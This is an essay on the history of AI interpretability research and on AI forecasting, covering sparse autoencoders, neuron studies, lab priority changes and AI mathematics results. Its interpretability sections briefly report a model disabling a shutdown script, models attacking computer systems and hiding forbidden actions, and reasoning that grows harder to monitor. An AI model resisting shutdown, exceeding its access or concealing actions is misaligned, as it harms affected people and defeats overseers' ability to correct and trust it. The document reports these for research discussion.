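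By May 2024, engineering had made sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work on a large model without bringing a complete account of it much closer. That month Anthropic applied SAEs with up to 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. The researchers found features for quite abstract ideas, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge that made the model mention the bridge constantly when they amplified it. But Anthropic also said it had found only a small part of what the model had learned, and that finding the rest with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had.

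Many people who heard about the Golden Gate Bridge feature never heard how much of a model's activity sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed to capture. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq (2024) complained that even the best SAEs of the time reconstructed this activity very badly, and that many people outside the field didn't realise this. He estimated that inserting an SAE into a model usually hurt its performance by more than the equivalent of a tenfold cut in training compute, which was the loss Gao and colleagues found for GPT-4.

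Bushnaq partly blamed the usual way of reporting loss, which makes a poor sparse autoencoder (SAE) look good. Leo Gao of OpenAI broadly agreed and called the standard percentage misleadingly large. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also agreed, but said that converting loss to computing power is difficult and guessed that SAEs could be useful anyway.

By then Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI, had made a much bolder claim to governments. While arguing against strict rules for open-source models in late 2023, it told the White House, and then a committee of the British House of Lords, that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem, which is that nobody can follow how an AI model reaches its conclusions.

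This was false. The most famous recent advance was a few weeks old and concerned a one-layer model, though the investors may have had other work in mind. Some interpretability researchers blamed the laboratories for publicity that encouraged such readings, while others said the investors had asserted something no researcher believed.

The investors deserve most of the blame for the claim that the problem was solved. Even Anthropic's optimistic sentence about engineering described work that nobody had done yet, so a careful reader couldn't have drawn that conclusion. The investors also stood to gain if governments believed the claim. But the laboratories could have made it easier to challenge by saying, as prominently as they announced their successes, how much of even the small model remained unexplained.

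### Optimists and critics in 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the urgency of interpretability in April 2025. He hoped for a tool that would work like a hospital scanner and find faults in even very advanced AI, and said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. Goodfire, an interpretability start-up that later employed Cammarata, was also publicly optimistic.

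Amodei's argument was partly a warning. He thought AI might become extremely powerful as early as 2026 or 2027, before the scanner was ready, so he wanted more people to work on the scanner. Someone can share his worry without sharing his confidence in the method. Unlike most claims in this history, his forecast has a date, so people will be able to check it.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott published the opposite view a month later. They argued that more than a decade of attempts to explain networks from their parts had produced little of practical use. They found this unsurprising because a network, like the weather or a brain, may be too complex to compress into an explanation that a person can follow. They preferred to study the broad patterns in a model's activity that correspond to concepts like honesty.

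A poor record is a fair reason for low expectations, but the argument from complexity applies mainly to complete explanations. A doctor can find a tumour without understanding the whole brain. Probes and steering vectors also need only a partial understanding of a model, and they are close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had made a different objection in August 2023, before the SAE boom. He reviewed the ways interpretability was supposed to make AI safer and argued that, for almost every one, some other approach looked more promising. Even if interpretability works, it may be a poor use of a researcher's time when a simpler method would do the job, as the later comparisons with ordinary probes also suggested.

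### What Google DeepMind couldn't learn from its scores

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) a lower priority in March 2025, after disappointing results in detecting harmful requests. On 1 December 2025, the team explained how it had come to spend so long on SAEs before getting those results.

The team had hoped that SAEs would turn any activation into something people could interpret. For much of 2024 it measured progress by how accurately an SAE reconstructed a model's activity with few active features, and it found designs that improved this score. But the team couldn't tell from the score whether it was getting closer to its original goal. A perfect score would have been very valuable, but nobody expected one, and the team didn't know what a smaller error meant or how small an error would be enough. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*,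 Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024.

Google DeepMind's team made the mistake of relying on a number that it could improve month after month. The improvements were real, but the team couldn't judge from them whether to continue. It now says that it made "significant tactical errors" and could have moved much faster.

As a remedy, it proposes proxy tasks, which have an objective result that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. One example is the challenge in which Marks and colleagues had others look for a hidden goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success would change your mind about how close the distant goal is. Rebuilding activity a little more accurately fails this test.

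The team also advises people to start with the simplest method. It did so when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, in some cases even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. The researchers began by reading the model's written reasoning, and saw that what looked like self-preservation was confusion over whether to finish its mathematics problems or accept the shutdown, since it had been told to do both. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the model.

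A common reply is that objective tasks will crowd out understanding, because researchers will chase whatever improves the result. Jack Lindsey, who leads an interpretability team at Anthropic, had some sympathy with this. Google DeepMind reports that he finds such tasks useful for checking a discovery at the end but not very helpful along the way. A project he supervised began with a vague question about what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to represent it. They could not have set the task of testing whether strengthening this direction made the model harder to manipulate until they had found it.

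Gao defended the older goal more directly, arguing within days of the announcement that fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing and that people were giving up on it too early.

Google DeepMind's team suggests that researchers explore for a fixed period, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that tests what they have found. It accepts that Lindsey's group can follow looser rules because the group has unusually good judgement and is often the first to study a new model. The team also admits that a task can mislead. For example, a lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do well in tests but miss real deception.

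Both sides want an objective test at some point, so they disagree mostly about when. A two-week limit would have saved a lot of effort on SAEs but might have ended the Assistant project too early. Nobody seems to have counted the explorations that produced nothing useful, and without that count we can't know which mistake is more common.

### The claim that networks are already clean

While attention was on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), some researchers had gone back to studying neurons. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) reported that neurons describe a language model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. This removed one of the main arguments for training an SAE.

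Cammarata's essay of October 2026 made the broader case and reached far more people. He had retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with newer design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep networks learn. He says 99–100% of the neurons in the new version's last layer are easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer of the original network.

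He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition were a response to lack of space, smaller networks should pack more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader ideas. For example, a small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger one had separate neurons for specific cars. This is a much better test than the original circuit, because the two explanations predict different results.

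For language models, Cammarata mainly reports figures for Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. A neuron that responds to trains when positive and to grief when negative would therefore count as two poles with one job each, rather than one neuron with two. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

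Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron develops new uses from old ones. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", went on to detect "diy", and finally also detected "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined unrelated things.

This explanation could be too flexible, because a clever person can find a link between almost any two things. MIT Technology Review reported that Cammarata now traces the neuron for cats and cars to a V shape that both contain. Watching a neuron develop during training gives better evidence, because the order of the steps can contradict the explanation. As a control, researchers could also show judges both real and random mixtures of topics and count how often they find a connection in each.

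Cammarata acknowledges that his numbers come from preliminary audits and depend on how many weak activations a researcher includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and whether to count that as one job or three is a matter of taste. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and doesn't think a single score is very important. He removed the score from a draft but restored it because early reviewers felt lost without a rough number.

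### How people received the essay

On 16 October Leiphone, a Chinese technology site, repeated the number without the caveats. It ran a headline saying that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, the figure of 99–100% applies to one layer of an image network.

*Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes researchers calling the essay a major moment in scientific history and the most important AI paper of the year. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire therefore had a lot to gain from a favourable reading, which is a reason to want outside tests but not evidence that the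 essay is wrong.

Other experts were much less enthusiastic. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Potts works on interpretability himself and had earlier written an assessment of the sceptics' arguments. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought the essay would mislead the public about the state of the field. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall outlook much.

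Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% measure different things, so they need not contradict each other. Cammarata's figure is like the share of a language's words that a person knows. Someone who knows 90% of them may still be unable to explain how a particular novel works. Cammarata agreed that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

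### Tests in November 2026

On 10 November, Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which studied one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many specialised blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

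The effect on the model's abilities could be larger than 2.9% sounds, because small changes in loss can correspond to large changes in computing power, as Qiu and colleagues found for optimizers. The result is still striking for such a drastic cut.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does, and another model used the descriptions to predict where the neuron would be active. The model was right 95% of the time when distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. This is a fairly easy test, because random text contains few near misses. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with estimates based on the description. The estimates repaired 73% of the maximum damage that the method could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

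Shone and Dunlap (2026), who work outside Goodfire, found support for part of this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels. In both cases it was adding the name "John", which is also the name of the fourth Gospel's author, so inputs that seem like an arbitrary mixture had the same effect on the output. In their samples, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% of cases or fewer.

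Shone and Dunlap then tried using neurons for safety work in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. For steering, neurons did about as well as trained methods. Neurons are therefore about as useful in practice as SAEs, and using them requires no extra training.

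The most direct challenge came on 28 November from a blogger's group, which tested whether the result for one model held for others. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports tests on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each model, the group measured how many neurons had to stay active on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%.

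In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed is about 20 times higher. All four families of ordinary (dense) models showed the same pattern.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
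| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Both trends are real, and people can make larger models sound simpler or more complicated depending on which one they cite. For someone who wants to follow a whole computation, the number of active neurons matters more. At one second per neuron, reading the descriptions for a single token would take about four hours in the smallest Gemma model and 79 hours in the largest. AI agents could read much faster, and most questions about a model won't involve every active neuron.

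The group also found that Goodfire's headline figure depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept about 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, but they left intact another expert that is always switched on. With that expert included, the model used about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the active neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent tidiness came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. The group hasn't checked whether this is also true of Goodfire's model, where the sorting depends much less on what the token is.

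None of this tests the claim that 90% of poles have one main job, because a network can need many neurons even if each has a clear job. The group measured how many neurons a model needs but hasn't yet measured how many of them make sense, although it plans a labelling study. The paper's title therefore claims more than the experiment supports, as Cammarata's does.

Whether networks use superposition is also less settled than the essay might suggest. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, agrees that neurons probably don't use it, because the interference would cause too much noise. But she expects something like it in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, where the need to save space is much greater. If she is right, clear neurons would be good news about only one part of the network.

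It is also unknown how far any of this applies to the best commercial models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that companies keep these models' designs secret, but thinks it reasonable to assume that at least some of the work will carry over.

### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic had done more than any other company to promote full decomposition, the plan to break a model into interpretable parts and describe how they work together. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise.

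Lindsey's reasons are mostly things AI systems had started to do. Claude and other models had attacked real people's computer systems and tried to hide actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did such things, and Lindsey considers this a natural question for interpretability.

He also worries that people will be less able to catch problems by reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, methods that inspect a model's internal activity will become more important. Reading the reasoning was enough in the shutdown case at Google DeepMind, but such cases may become less common.

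A year earlier, Lindsey had been among those who warned against focusing too much on objective tasks. His team hasn't adopted all of Google DeepMind's approach, but both groups now agree that researchers should show interpretability is useful for current safety problems.

### Hype, trial and error, or changed circumstances

Anyone who sees this history as hype can cite the investors who told governments that the problem was solved and the headline about 99% of neurons. Both went far beyond anything the researchers had written. The researchers usually described the limits of their work accurately, but in less prominent places than the title or announcement. *Zoom In* was speculative, the toy models were deliberately simplified, and Cammarata's essay presents a working hypothesis, although its title includes the words "already clean".

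The researchers' change of course, though, looks like ordinary trial and error, in which most ideas fail and the field moves on. Hype doesn't explain it, because people who only wanted attention would have had little reason to publish experiments in which their favourite method did worse than an ordinary probe, or to say that they had learned almost nothing in six months. Cammarata even attacked his own most famous example.

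Google DeepMind's team, however, thinks its own trial and error was wasteful. The comparison with ordinary probes needed no new invention, and researchers could have made it much earlier if they hadn't been trying to improve a reconstruction score. Expectations probably contributed, because a team that expects to explain a network completely has less reason to ask whether the parts it has found so far are useful.

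Changed circumstances matter more in Anthropic's case than in Google DeepMind's. Lindsey cites events and measurements from 2026 that nobody could have used in 2023. Google DeepMind's team also says that more capable models gave it better things to study, but it cites disappointment with the ambitious work too, and its March 2025 decision followed directly from poor results. An organisation that changes its plans will naturally prefer to say that the world has changed, so its account of its reasons deserves some caution, though Lindsey's reasons are at least specific enough for others to check.

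The history of neurons is harder to classify. In 2023 researchers found that fewer than 2% of neurons were interpretable, and in 2026 they found that about 90% of neuron poles were, but the models, the tools and the standard for interpretability all changed in between. If most neurons in the old models were uninterpretable, giving up on them was reasonable at the time, and better model designs have since made neurons easier to interpret. If the old tools were too weak, the field spent three years working around a problem that didn't exist. Researchers could test this by applying the tools and standards of 2026 to the models of 2023.

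## Other first successes, and the record of forecasts built on them

When Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was engineering, it was reasoning from a small success to a much larger one. AI researchers have argued like this since the 1950s. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Our method solves a restricted case.
2. The full problem is the same kind of problem, only bigger.
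3. Therefore the same method will solve the full problem if we put in more effort.

A demonstration supports only the first statement, but the conclusion depends on the second, the continuity premise. People who take this premise for granted commit the first-step fallacy. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012) credits the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel with the name and compares the mistake to climbing a hill and expecting to reach the sky by carrying on.

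Sometimes the full problem is the same kind as the one already solved but is still out of reach. Suppose a program makes plans by trying every possible sequence of actions, with five choices at each step, and can try a million sequences a second. It can find any 12-step plan in about four minutes, but a 20-step plan could take three years and a 30-step plan about 30 million years. Muehlhauser (2016), reviewing early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1982 Fortune article which said that AI researchers had usually run into this kind of growth when they tried to go further.

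In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell listed four fallacies, starting with the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. A reader agreed in *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* that this "first-step" fallacy is real, but objected that success on a narrow task often carries over to similar ones. For example, Google DeepMind moved quickly from AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, to MuZero, which plays several games. Progress can therefore extend from one narrow task to similar ones and still stop short of general intelligence.

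In *The First-Step Fallacy*, a lesson for students, Bergstrom and West use the term for the belief that further progress is inevitable because recent progress has been surprisingly large. Further progress isn't inevitable, but a long run of improvements is better evidence for it than a single success, because each improvement again tests the assumption that progress is continuous.

A fallacious argument for success isn't evidence of failure, since its conclusion may still be true, and a different method may reach the goal when the original one doesn't. Dreyfus nevertheless went on to say that there was no reason to think researchers were making progress towards AI, or even that AI was possible.

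### Translation and the perceptron

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters a computer that translated more than 60 Russian sentences into English. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules, and its designers had chosen sentences it could handle. Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that machines might be translating several languages in important fields within three to five years.

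Twelve years later, a committee advising the US government reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to soon. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects, according to a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes.

Bar-Hillel had explained part of the difficulty in 1960 with the sentence "The box was in the pen". If a child has been looking for a toy box, the pen must be a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator has to know this and can't learn it from a longer dictionary or more grammar rules. The 1954 demonstration had avoided the problem by using a tiny vocabulary.

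Bar-Hillel thought that no imaginable program could make this choice. Today's language models can, without being given a dictionary. They learn to represent word meanings while learning to predict the next word in huge amounts of text (Fortune, 2026). Bar-Hillel was right that the method favoured by the optimists of 1954 would fail, but wrong to rule out every other method.

In July 1958, the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network invented by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. At the presentation, a computer learned in about 50 tries to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to eventually walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious.

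A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. Suppose it should output yes if exactly one of two lights is on, and no otherwise. Each light's weight must then be above the threshold. The threshold can't be negative, because the output must be no when both lights are off. The two weights together are then also above the threshold, so the perceptron wrongly outputs yes when both lights are on, no matter how much it is trained.

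Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in a 1969 book, and funding for neural networks soon dwindled to almost nothing, according to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes. The proofs applied to simple networks, and adding another layer solves the two-lights problem. Networks with many layers now generate text and speech and recognise pictures. The funders had overgeneralised from the failure of the simplest networks, much as the Navy had from the cards.

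### Crystals and computer chips

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, which the company compared to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. About 380,000 of them should be stable, meaning that they wouldn't break down into other compounds, according to calculations. Chemists still have to find out how to make a predicted crystal and whether it is useful.

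The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Google DeepMind stood by the paper, which reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. That result is good evidence that many of the predictions are right, but it doesn't show that the compounds are useful. It also doesn't give a success rate, since nobody counted the predicted crystals that chemists tried and failed to make.

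On the same day, a team at Berkeley reported that its robotic A-Lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 attempted. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that none of the compounds were new. Many of the predicted crystals had two metals in separate, regular positions, but in the real samples the metals had probably mixed at random, which would make them known compounds. The lab's software did not reliably distinguish ordered from mixed crystals using X-ray measurements.

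Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley work, replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that people could analyse the samples better. A robot that chooses recipes, mixes powders and heats them without help is still an advance. But the headline number depended on the weakest part of the system, the software used to identify what the robot had made.

The argument over chip layout is harder to settle. In 2021, Google researchers reported in Nature that a system trained by reinforcement learning could arrange the blocks of a computer chip in under six hours, at least as well as human experts. A group led by Andrew Kahng in San Diego rebuilt the method and found that older techniques and a commercial tool often did better. Google's researchers replied that the group had not pre-trained the system on earlier chips, had used far less computing power and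 had stopped training too early.

Nature investigated the paper, did not retract it, and published an addendum in 2024. Google has used the method for several generations of its chips, so the company evidently finds it useful. Outsiders can't repeat the main comparison because the chip designs are secret. As with the optimizers, a retest under poor conditions can fail to show a real advance.

### The Erdős problems

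The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution.

The research behind the announcement was useful and modest. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Sawhney had tried using ChatGPT to search the literature, and it gave him a reference for one problem. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11. The answers were correct, and the only mistake was about who had found them first.

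People can make the same mistake when they count human progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that Bloom's site changed 111 problems from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, but that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier.

In the months after the announcement, AI tools helped move about 100 more problems to "solved", mostly by searching the literature. But in at least two cases a language model produced an original, valid proof with little human help, according to the Scientific American article, as quoted by Human Progress. Anyone who concluded from October's embarrassment that AI could only look things up would soon have been wrong.

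For a project called First Proof, a group of mathematicians set a test of ten questions that they had answered in their own research but had not published, so that literature searches couldn't help. They released the questions on 5 February 2026 and the answers eight days later, according to Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, which is generally sceptical of the publicity around AI and mathematics.

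### Mathematics in 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. A week later, people adapted its technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. The idea was new enough for other mathematicians to use, so nobody could explain the result as something the model had found in the existing literature.

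Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls such results an "existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research mathematics, but they don't show how often it does so.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

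OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 were roughly 9% of its attempts, and the full solutions were about 6%. An earlier announcement had reported a success rate of 45%. For problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for years, 9% is remarkable. But someone who saw only the 372 papers might expect the model to solve the next problem they gave it, when it would probably fail.

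One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that no zeros lie in the outer part of the region where they could have been. Nobody had previously proved this for any strip of fixed width. The mathematician Tim Santens said he had thought the result was "complete science fiction", in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used internal Claude models to prove the whole hypothesis.

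These are the most famous successes, so they can't show how AI does on open problems in general. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) used a list that doesn't depend on the outcome. He ranked open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of papers mention them, then counted how many had been solved.

| Rank of the problem | Solved from 1975 to 2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Increase in the yearly rate |
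|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

In six months, AI systems and people working with them solved 32 of the top 100 problems, more than mathematicians had solved from 1992 to 2025. The rate was high at every level of the list, so AI wasn't just solving obscure problems. Counterexamples made up only a fifth of the AI results in the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, although some people had suspected earlier in the year that language models were mainly good at finding them.

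The ranking measures attention rather than importance, and 68 of the top 100 problems were still open.

### What people predicted in the 1960s

Forecasts are a better test of optimism and scepticism than case histories, provided that someone wrote the forecasts down in advance and scores all of them, including the dull ones. Case histories aren't a fair test, because the people who tell them already know how they ended.

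Muehlhauser traced many early forecasts to their original sources. He found that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate it in retelling it. In 1960, for example, Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. People quote this as a forecast of human-level AI, but in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and in some kinds of problem solving.

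In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Another researcher complained that the reporter had described seeing a robot go down a hallway when nobody had shown the reporter a demonstration. Some of the hype now attributed to researchers may therefore have come from journalists, although Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

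A 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists gives a more representative picture. About 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought it would take longer, which meant after 2022. The other 59% were too optimistic, but most of them were much more cautious than the famous quotations suggest.

Some well-known scientists were openly doubtful. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that really good translation would require a machine to have some notion of meaning, which might take a long time. Dreyfus criticised the methods of the day in a 1965 report, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct, "for roughly the right reasons". Muehlhauser guessed that if he had studied the field in those years, he might have believed the hype after less than 15 hours, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than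 40.

The hype of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Muehlhauser thinks most of the excitement was about narrow commercial uses like this, not human-level AI. A success on one narrow task is much better evidence for claims about such uses than for claims about human-level AI.

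Muehlhauser also warned against drawing strong conclusions from the surviving forecasts. About 70% of the 65 individual forecasts he classified came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people interviewed for a single series in 2011 and 2012. Scientists who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

### Forecasts that were too slow

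In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of recent forecasts, many of them his own. Several came from a panel in which AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) answered the same questions in advance. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

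| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long people need | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
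| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of an open mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Their median forecast was nearly 28 years too late. Todd had given the same event a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

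These five misses are weaker evidence about forecasters than they look, because they aren't independent. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd says many of his early forecasts were halfway between the old trend and the new one. When the faster trend continued, those forecasts failed together. He had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, but on the curve these scores follow, it is as big as a rise from 10% to 20%. Shannon warned in 1963 that people extrapolate in a straight line while technology tends to grow exponentially.

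Scoring forecasts early can also make forecasters look too pessimistic. Todd wrote in October about several forecasts for the end of December. A forecast that was too low could already have been proved wrong by October, while one that was too high still had two months to come true. Todd mentions one possible example, his own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of the year. But this bias can't explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94%.

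One well-known forecast predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might reach superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that estimate to about 75% in July. The forecast was still closer than most of its critics expected. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

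Looking only at the boldest forecasts leads to a very different conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records the "loudest" public predictions about AI. Five had a settled result by August, and the only one that had come true was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The misses included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

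The ledger's results are compatible with Todd's. People who make loud predictions tend to give early dates, which are the first to pass. The ledger also counts a forecast as a miss whether it was too early by six months or completely wrong. Todd's rule of thumb is that what AI company leaders said would happen in six months usually took six to 18, so the ledger would have counted many of their forecasts as misses even though they were fairly accurate.

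Prominent sceptics have poor records too. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, Luu checked a November 2024 talk in which Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue rose by 22% the following year, to $201 billion. That doesn't prove that Meta's AI works well, but Zitron's prediction was about the business. Luu had also reviewed futurists in 2022 and found that they were usually wrong.

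### Were the sceptics wrong about mathematics?

Bergstrom and West begin their lesson by listing hopes that they think depend on the first-step fallacy. The first is that language models "can't do math yet, but they will only get better". The lesson includes a search result from January 2025, so the progress they doubted arrived less than two years after they wrote it.

They were still right that past progress alone didn't guarantee it. But they gave mistaken reasons for expecting models to improve only "somewhat". They thought companies would run out of human writing to train on, and that models trained on the output of other models would get worse, like a photocopy of a photocopy. Training on model output is a smaller problem in mathematics, because a computer can check many of the answers. Reinforcement learning can then reward only the attempts that pass the check, so the mistakes in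 the others don't spread.

The next hope on their list, that models would write good scientific papers, is much further from coming true. When Kirgis and colleagues gave agents open-ended research questions in 2026, the original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. Results in mathematics are therefore weak evidence about work that a computer can't check.

The Olympiad result of July 2025 was a first step in the strict sense. AI models solved five of the six problems, but these were puzzles with known answers, and as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) explains, solving them didn't have to mean progress on open questions. Todd also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights. It was sensible to doubt the continuity premise, but the premise turned out to be true in this case.

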